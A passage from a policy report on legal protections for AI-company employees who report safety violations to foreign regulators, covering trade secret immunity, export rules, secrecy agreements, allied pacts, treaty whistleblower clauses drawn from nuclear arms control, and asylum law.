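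Other proposals would reduce the employer's leverage over employees' pay and immigration status. Median total pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000, according to self-reported figures, and roughly half of it is equity. It is unclear whether "back pay" includes unvested shares, so Gitau and colleagues would name equity in the bill. They also propose giving employees on visas a work permit and protection from deportation for up to two years. The government would grant both once the employee made a credible case of retaliation, since she might have to leave the country long before she won in court.

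None of these amendments would add foreign regulators to the list of protected recipients. But Gitau and colleagues propose protecting some disclosures to the press, for example when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. If Congress adopted that change alone, an American employee might be protected for telling a newspaper about a danger but not for telling the AI Office in confidence.

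### Adding foreign authorities to the trade secret immunity

Congress could let people disclose trade secrets to a short list of foreign authorities, much as they can already disclose them to American officials. The amendment described here is an original suggestion, and none of the three proposals contains it. It would change section 1833(b) in three ways:

- add officials of a "designated foreign authority" to the people who may receive a trade secret in confidence
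- state that a "violation of law" includes a breach of a law that the designated authority enforces
- state that the immunity covers economic espionage under section 1831

The last change may be unnecessary, because the immunity already applies to "any Federal or State trade secret law". But a court could read that phrase more narrowly, and an employee who faces up to 15 years in prison should not have to take that risk.

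The U.S. government could choose which foreign authorities may receive protected reports the way it approves countries under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets certain foreign governments request data directly from American technology companies. Under that law, the attorney general, with the secretary of state's approval, certifies that a country meets a list of legal standards. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement with that country. For safety reports, the standards could include secure storage, a legal duty of confidentiality and a record of keeping informants' names secret.

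The current immunity sets no express limit on how much an employee may disclose. Congress would probably want a limit on disclosures to foreign recipients, and it could adopt the Whistleblower Directive's rule that a disclosure must be necessary to reveal the breach. The amendment would then protect disclosure of most of item B, but not of the code and the weights (items C and D), which would fail that test.

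The law would need different wording for reports to regulators and reports to evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models but enforces no law, so an employee who writes to it about a dangerous but legal model is not reporting a violation. Congress could extend the immunity to reports of a substantial and specific danger, but this would probably lead to more disputes about what the employee needed to disclose.

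### An export license exception for safety reports

BIS, which runs the export rules, could create an exception for safety reports without Congress. This suggestion is also original to this report. The smallest useful step would be to extend the existing exception for cooperating governments to EU institutions, since it now refers only to national governments.

A dedicated exception could go further by letting a person send technology to a designated authority as part of a safety report, if the authority agreed not to pass it on. The exception should not cover source code, model weights or instructions for making weapons. A model's answers in a weapons test may be the most alarming part of the report, but the employee can write that the model gave working answers without attaching them.

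The exception would help with item B mainly by giving employees certainty, since most of that report can probably go to Belgium without a license already. An employee cannot know whether BIS has privately ordered her company to get a license, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, and she can face a civil penalty for an honest mistake. The exception should therefore apply despite any private order that she had no reason to know about, and protect her from penalties if she reasonably believed that her report qualified.

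BIS could withdraw such an exception as quickly as it created it, so a statute would be safer. Neither change would cover military technical data, which the State Department controls under separate rules.

### Barring companies from enforcing secrecy agreements

For someone who sends only item A, the main risks are dismissal and a contract claim. Grassley's bill would address both for the reports it protects, because no contract could waive the rights it gives. But those rights would probably not cover a letter to EU regulators in Brussels, so the company could still sue over one.

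The bill also does little for an employee who has not yet decided whether to report. Sayidali and colleagues cite a federal audit report from March 2026, which found that broad secrecy agreements discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues would therefore make it unlawful for a company to maintain, or threaten to enforce, an agreement that could reasonably be understood to restrict a protected report. Their model is the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

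Congress could extend these protections to reports made to foreign regulators by adding "including a designated foreign authority" after "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", and by adding breaches of that authority's AI laws to what an employee may report. This extension is an original suggestion. It would let the researcher report item A almost freely, because the company could neither dismiss her for doing so nor sue her for breach of contract. It would also strengthen her position on item B if Congress changed the trade secret immunity at the same time.

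California could make a similar change without Congress, because employment and contract law are mostly state matters. The legislature could add foreign agencies and breaches of foreign AI law to section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. A state cannot give immunity from federal prosecution, but item A hardly needs that immunity. This change looks the most achievable, since California has already passed an AI whistleblower law and Congress has not. A federal law that overrode state AI rules could undo the change.

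### An American office that passes reports on

LawAI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law create a formal way to report, such as a hotline or a designated government office. LawAI suggested that BIS might run it, and argued that such a channel could ease companies' fears about their secrets, especially if it were the only one the law protected. Letting the office forward reports abroad would be an addition to LawAI's proposal. It could work like this:

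1. The employee gives the office her evidence in confidence.
2. The office removes her name, classified information and anything that needs an export license.
3. Within 30 days, it sends the rest to the designated foreign authority or gives her written reasons for refusing.
4. If it refuses or misses the deadline, it must tell Congress, and she may send the foreign authority a statement without secrets.

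The trade secret immunity already protects an employee's report to the office if she suspects a violation of American law. Congress would have to expressly authorize the office to share companies' trade secrets, because federal officials otherwise risk prosecution for doing so. With that authority, the office could share most of item B. It could also remove classified test results from a report and send the useful parts, which an employee cannot safely do herself.

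CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could plausibly host a channel for these reports. Under the draft Great American AI Act, it would analyze audits of the largest developers, test models with allies and coordinate with similar institutions abroad. But it would also speed up AI adoption and work with industry. An inspector general would be more independent, though less likely to understand a test report.

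The gateway's main weakness is that it would let the American government decide what a foreign regulator learns. An administration that disliked the AI Act could block every report. The gateway would therefore work better alongside direct reporting than in place of it.

None of these changes would let an employee send classified information abroad herself. According to Capitol Releases, Representative Rashida Tlaib has proposed an amendment to a defense bill that would stop the government from using the Espionage Act against people who expose its corruption and wrongdoing. The amendment might help someone who reveals that an agency hid a dangerous test result, but not someone who reveals a company's missing evaluation, because that is not government wrongdoing.

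### The argument from reciprocity

The United States already encourages people in other countries to report to its regulators. Mainoo and Mukhi (2026), in *Whistleblowing in Focus*, note that non-citizens can receive awards from the SEC, although the statute does not mention nationality. According to Bullock and Arnold, the program has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers.

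Congress is considering the same approach to AI chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, introduced in the Senate in April 2025 and in the House that November, would make people who report export violations eligible for awards modeled on the SEC's. The bill expressly includes non-citizens, so an employee in Beijing who told BIS about a smuggling network could qualify for an award, but would risk prison under Chinese law.

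Because the United States pays foreigners for such reports, there is a case for letting Americans send proof of a breach to an ally's regulator, but not for letting them send code. It is hard to defend paying foreigners while threatening Americans with prison for similar reports, since in both cases a regulator wants evidence about a company that does business in its market. But there are two good objections to this comparison. The United States rewards foreign informants without giving them immunity from their own countries' laws, so it is not asking other governments to do what it refuses to do. AI test methods may also be more useful to a hostile state than evidence of accounting fraud.

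Reciprocity may be more useful as a bargaining tool. The United States could designate British authorities on condition that Britain stopped treating reports to certain American authorities as a possible crime under section 2 of its National Security Act. British ministers could also act without waiting for a treaty by adding the AI Security Institute to the list of "prescribed persons" by order, which would make it easier for British employees to report to it.

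### Would safeguards answer the objections?

Critics could object that protecting these reports would give spies an excuse, that recipients might leak the reports, that foreign regulators might use them to help their own industries, and that the United States would lose control of its technology. The law could help address these concerns by listing approved recipients, limiting how they use the information, and requiring notice to an American authority.

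| Objection | Approved list | Limits on use | Notice to an American authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover for espionage | Strong answer | Little help | Some help, because investigators can check a suspect's story |
| Leaks from the recipient | Partial answer, if security is a condition | Little help | Helps only after a leak |
| Favours to foreign industry | Partial answer | Partial answer, but hard to enforce | Some help |
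| Loss of American control | Partial answer | Partial answer | Strong answer, but risky for the employee |

LawAI recognises that even a domestic whistleblower law, if very broad, could protect people who take secrets to a competitor or help a foreign power copy a dangerous capability. A list of approved recipients would prevent most of this, because a disclosure to a Chinese ministry or a rival company would not qualify. Linwei Ding and Xiaoqing Zheng could not have used the immunity, since neither reported anything to a regulator. A spy might send Brussels a genuine report to disguise giving the code to someone else, but the immunity would not cover that other disclosure.

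Leaks are harder to prevent, because no certificate can rule out another mistake like the one that exposed Stanley Adams. Companies already face some of this risk, since the AI Office can demand their test reports and source code. But a company can negotiate secure access before it hands anything over, and it has no such chance when an employee uploads its documents. The best protection is to keep items C and D outside the immunity, so that a leak would reveal how a company tested its model but not how to build it.

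The concern that these reports could help foreign companies has some basis, since the EU's AI Office also promotes AI development in Europe. US law could require the office to limit how it uses a report, through a promise similar to the one the Federal Trade Commission requires before it shares material abroad. The United States could hardly check whether the office kept that promise, but it could stop protecting reports to an authority that broke it. A list of missing tests would give a European developer little advantage anyway.

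The strongest objection to these changes is that they would let one employee decide that a foreign government should see an American company's secrets. Requiring her to notify an American agency in advance would answer that objection, but the agency could then stop her, or end her career by telling her employer. A better rule would require the foreign authority to notify the agency within a set time after receiving the report. The notice would describe the material without identifying the sender, and the agency could not pass it to the company. The government would then know what had left the country but could not block the disclosure. For material that could do serious harm abroad, the government should keep the power to block disclosure, and the employee should have to use the gateway.

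The approved list would give the US government a great deal of control, which could make the protection unreliable. A president in a trade dispute with the EU might remove the AI Office from it overnight. Congress should therefore require public notice before a removal takes effect, and the immunity should still cover every report sent while the authority was on the list.

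## Could an international agreement protect these reports?

An international agreement could bar the reporter's own government from prosecuting her for telling a foreign authority about a danger, which no foreign country's law can do alone. No such agreement exists for AI. The most detailed draft is part of a proposal to halt the development of superintelligence, which no government has adopted. A narrower pact between allies would be easier to reach, but it would still need new laws in each country.

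### What a treaty could add

If the United States and the EU agreed not to prosecute people for reporting to each other's authorities, the United States would breach the agreement by charging someone for reporting to EU authorities. The EU could then object as a party to the agreement rather than as an outsider.

An international agreement would have to protect informants explicitly. Switzerland's 1972 trade agreement with the European Economic Community did not mention them, so it gave Stanley Adams no protection. Afterwards, the European Parliament's committee could only seek Swiss assurances for future informants.

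A treaty would protect employees in an American court only if it took effect by itself or Congress passed a law to carry it out, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). British courts would apply the treaty only if Parliament passed an Act. The researcher in San Francisco would therefore still need Congress to widen the trade secret immunity. The treaty would give Congress a reason to do so and make it harder for a later government to reverse the change quietly.

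### Article X of the superintelligence draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on AI substantially smarter than humans. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Because the two governments would not trust each other, much of the treaty covers how to detect cheating, and Article X treats insiders as an important source of evidence.

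Article X protects anyone who in good faith gives the coalition or a member state credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, such as hidden chips or a false declaration. It also covers other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. The person can be an employee, contractor, official, supplier or researcher, and the protection extends to relatives and close associates who help her or are at risk because of her report. Member states would have to:

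- prevent retaliation, including dismissal, visa cancellation, imprisonment, and civil or criminal action
- treat any confidentiality or non-disparagement term that limits a protected report as void
- set up reporting channels that work with the treaty body's own secure channel, which can accept anonymous reports
- reveal a reporter's identity only when strictly necessary, and with measures to protect her
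- offer her and her family asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and safe transit

A state that mistreated a whistleblower or leaked her name would violate the treaty. The coalition's Executive Council could respond by requiring more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. Adams, by contrast, could only sue for damages.

Two other parts of Article X could undermine this protection. The treaty body must pass all the information it receives to the United States and China without filtering it. A Chinese engineer's report about a secret Chinese project would therefore reach the Chinese government, and the draft does not explain how this fits with the duty to protect her identity. The Executive Council must also reach consensus before a suspected site can be inspected. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could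 block an inspection of its own laboratories.

The San Francisco researcher would gain little from Article X. Her company broke the EU's AI Act, not this treaty, so she would have to show that skipping the evaluation created a serious risk of human extinction. The draft would also prohibit her company from training a new model large enough for the AI Act to presume that it poses systemic risk. That presumption applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is ten times the draft's limit.

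Scher and colleagues wrote these protections partly because the nuclear treaties have none. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has benefited from intelligence that governments share. But neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's inspection agreements would protect an informant from her own government, so she would have to rely on her country's laws.

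### Making conversations with inspectors routine

A treaty could also protect informants by hiding them among colleagues who talk to inspectors regularly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. Baker also co-wrote the study of 30 whistleblower cases discussed earlier.

One proposal sets out six largely independent ways, or "layers", of checking whether states obey rules on large-scale AI. Three use either security features built into AI chips or separate devices attached to the chips. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Much of the hardware still needs development and testing, but a whistleblower programme could start with little preparation.

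A large AI project also has many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A secret data centre would also involve builders, equipment suppliers and maintenance staff.

A government determined to hide a violation might intercept a whistleblower's messages as well as punish her. Encrypted messaging does not help someone whose computer is compromised or who works under video surveillance. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure that takes place in person:

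1. The company regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. Every visit lasts the same time, so a long conversation does not give anyone away.
2. An employee reads what her company has declared about her own work. A representative of each side supervises her, but neither can see the screen.
3. She tells the inspectors whether the declaration is wrong, within limits that both sides have agreed.

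This procedure can work even if the employee doesn't know that anyone has broken the rules. An engineer might notice only that the declaration's description of a training run doesn't match the run she worked on.

Under the agreed limits, she could describe a violation and tell inspectors where to look, but she could not hand over models, data or code outside a secure system. In the worked example, she could give the inspectors item A (the statement about the missing evaluation) and perhaps some findings from item B (the test report). Items C (the code) and D (the weights) would stay with the company.

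People could also reveal a violation by accident in interviews, for example by giving conflicting accounts. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Baker and colleagues also explain how the programme could fail. A government could limit a violation to a small, loyal and closely watched group, or leave the people who know about it off the list of visitors. Inspectors could check the list against published research and social media, but that would be less useful for a secret military team. Financial rewards might encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can independently confirm a report. AI could also reduce the number of human witnesses by taking over more engineering work.

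Nobody has tried this procedure at an AI company, and it requires the government being inspected to cooperate. It would work best in a large commercial laboratory, where hundreds of people could have been the source. If only five people knew about a violation, regular visits would do little to hide which of them had reported it.

### Citizen reporting in arms control

The idea of asking citizens to report their own governments is almost as old as nuclear weapons. In 1946, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that civil society help check compliance with nuclear treaties, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop.

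*Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) describes the proposals that followed. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted to revise the United Nations Charter so that anyone who knew of a disarmament violation had to report it to UN inspectors, and no country could punish them for doing so. Lewis Bohn, an analyst at RAND, wanted each government to make it a crime to hide a violation from the international inspectors. Szilard suggested in 1961 that the accused government should pay the informant a million dollars tax-free, which she would have to return if her information proved false.

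The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. He argued that technical inspection could verify deep cuts in nuclear arsenals but not their complete abolition, because a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail other states. He therefore thought a treaty should make reporting violations both a right and a legal duty, and that each member state should write that duty into its own law.

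Rotblat cites a 1958 opinion poll in six countries as evidence that people would cooperate. Most people in each country supported a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and at least half said they would report one themselves. Scientists and engineers were more willing than other people, at 84% against 69%. But respondents risked nothing by telling a pollster that they would report their government, and all six countries were democracies.

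The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention contains the fullest version of Rotblat's idea. Lawyers, scientists and disarmament campaigners first drafted it in 1997, and the United Nations circulated an updated text in 2008 at the request of Costa Rica and Malaysia. The convention's duty to report overrides national security laws and employment contracts. A state may not arrest, prosecute or try anyone for giving information about a suspected violation to the treaty's agency or a national authority. This wording is clearer than the superintelligence draft's general ban on retaliation.

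The Model Convention also lets a person appeal to the agency if her own country rules against her because of information she gave the agency, and the agency's decision is final. Other member states must grant her asylum if she is in danger at home. Someone who confesses to a violation before the agency learns of it from another source may escape punishment, which could help an AI employee who approved the release she later reports. Bracketed wording leaves some questions open, including whether a person who reports must act in good faith and whether the agency may pay her.

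None of this has bound any government. Before the final round of talks on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Mian, Patton and Glaser argued in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2017) that insiders would be especially valuable for exposing weapons research. Researchers proposed a "Rotblat clause" to protect people who reported violations, but the negotiators did not agree to it.

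### Would such a clause have protected Vanunu or Mirzayanov?

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs and a description of the country's secret weapons programme to the *Sunday Times* in London in 1986. Before the newspaper published them, an Israeli agent lured him to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. A court convicted him of treason and espionage after a closed trial. He served an 18-year sentence, much of it in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 Israel barred him from leaving the country. Mian and colleagues note that he said he acted because the danger of the programme had alarmed him.

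A treaty like the Model Convention would not have helped Vanunu, because Israel would have had to join it, and Israel has not joined even the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also went to a newspaper, whereas the Model Convention's ban on prosecution covers information given to the agency or a national authority. Even asylum would not necessarily have kept him safe from a government willing to break another country's laws, since he was already abroad when Israel seized him.

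Vil Mirzayanov's case is more encouraging. He was a chemist at a Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons. In September 1992 he and a colleague, Lev Fyodorov, revealed in the newspaper *Moscow News* that Russia had developed a new kind of nerve agent while helping negotiate a global ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov that October and charged him with revealing state secrets. After protests from scientists and Western governments, prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994, and he later moved to the United States.

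Mirzayanov had information that a treaty body would want, and his government was willing to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the convention opened for signature only in January 1993, did not take effect until 1997, and has no clause protecting informants. If it had been in force with such a clause, he could have reported confidentially to the inspectors in The Hague, and Russia would have violated the treaty by prosecuting him. Russia might have prosecuted him anyway, but foreign governments could have objected on legal as well as moral grounds.

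These cases suggest that a reporting clause would be most useful in a country that has joined the treaty and cares what the other members think, and least useful in one that stays outside, which may have the most to hide.

### Why would states resist?

A reporting clause would legalize reports that governments now punish as spying. The Princeton workshop report says that American fears of espionage helped defeat the early proposals, and that governments then developed their own surveillance planes and satellites. Rotblat admitted that reporting one's own country carries a "taint of disloyalty" and that his plan would require states to give up some sovereignty.

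Paying whistleblowers makes the problem worse. Scher and colleagues note that payments could encourage more people to report, but that governments might see them as paying citizens to defect. Rotblat also doubted rewards, because he thought people should report out of moral duty and feared that money would attract false claims. A hostile government could also flood the system with bogus reports to discredit it. Rotblat would therefore have ignored all anonymous reports, but that would have excluded many people with good reason to be afraid. An anonymous inbox that allows follow-up questions, like the EU AI Office's, is a better solution.

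Interest in the idea has revived, but it has not produced a treaty. A US State Department speech, *New Partnerships for Combating the Threat of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, presented Rotblat's plan as a way to build confidence in a world without nuclear weapons. Hinderstein and Hartigan (2012) asked whether public information could help when states hesitate to accept more intrusive inspections, but warned that such methods raise moral and legal questions. Bansak (2012) discussed formal whistleblowing systems among other methods and found it hard to be "completely sanguine" about their prospects.

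Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption, which the United States, Britain, China and the EU have all joined, requires each state only to "consider" protecting people who report corruption to the competent authorities. It does not mention foreign authorities. If this is the most that nearly every government would accept for corruption, which they all officially oppose, a worldwide ban on prosecuting people who reveal AI secrets seems very unlikely in the next few years.

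### A narrower pact between allies

The United States could more plausibly reach an agreement with Britain or the EU. The outline that follows is this report's own suggestion. Each side would promise not to prosecute anyone who confidentially reported a breach of the other side's AI law to that side's named authorities. The limits on what a person may send could match those in the trade secret amendment suggested earlier, with classified material also excluded. Each side would also change its law to block civil claims over the same reports.

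Such a pact would be easier to accept than the superintelligence draft because it would not ban any AI development or reward anyone for exposing an ally's military secrets. The United States and Britain already share classified intelligence and have a data-access agreement under the CLOUD Act.

However, Britain, the easiest partner, would also be the least useful because its AI Security Institute has no enforcement powers. The EU AI Office has them, but the US government might refuse to help American employees report to a regulator whose rules it dislikes. A pact with Britain could still set a precedent if it also covered reports of serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

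The two governments could start without a treaty. Senior officials in both countries must already approve the most serious trade secret charges, so both governments could publish a policy of refusing approval when someone has made an honest, limited report to a named authority of the other country. This would address the most frightening risk, criminal prosecution, and would be far quicker than creating a new statute or an American office that forwards reports. However, a later government could withdraw the policy, and companies could still sue.

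### Would refugee law help?

An employee facing prosecution at home might ask for asylum abroad. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, a refugee is someone outside her country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of her race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. The list does not mention whistleblowers, and Scher and colleagues think states may need to amend or supplement the Convention to cover them.

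Prosecution under an ordinary criminal law is not usually persecution. The San Francisco researcher would have to show that the charge was a pretext, that the punishment would be grossly excessive, or that the government was punishing her for her political opinion. An American appeals court accepted in *Grava v. INS* (2000) that exposing corrupt officials can express a political opinion. A complaint that a private company skipped a test is less obviously political, unless the government has adopted protecting that company as a policy. If she sent the model's weights, the host country might also argue that she had committed a serious non-political crime, which would exclude her from refugee status.

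She would also have to reach the host country first. Norway refused Vanunu asylum in 2004 because he had applied from abroad. Edward Snowden applied to about twenty countries in 2013, and several European governments turned him down for the same reason. In 2015 the European Parliament voted 285 to 281 to urge EU countries to protect him, but the vote was not binding and none of them took him in. European governments may be just as reluctant to describe an American trade secret prosecution as persecution.

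States are more generous to informants from rival states. Scher and colleagues point to a 1949 American law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred people a year, plus their families, and to a 1992 law that offered 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Both laws served American interests, and neither gave anyone a right to enter.

The engineer in Beijing would therefore have a better asylum claim than the researcher in San Francisco. She could face many years in prison for sending even item A to Brussels, and a host country might accept that China was punishing her for a political opinion China attributed to her. But if the authorities had restricted her travel, she could not reach the border to make the claim. The travel documents and safe transit promised in the superintelligence draft are meant for someone in her position, but they would help only if China had signed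 the treaty and let her leave.
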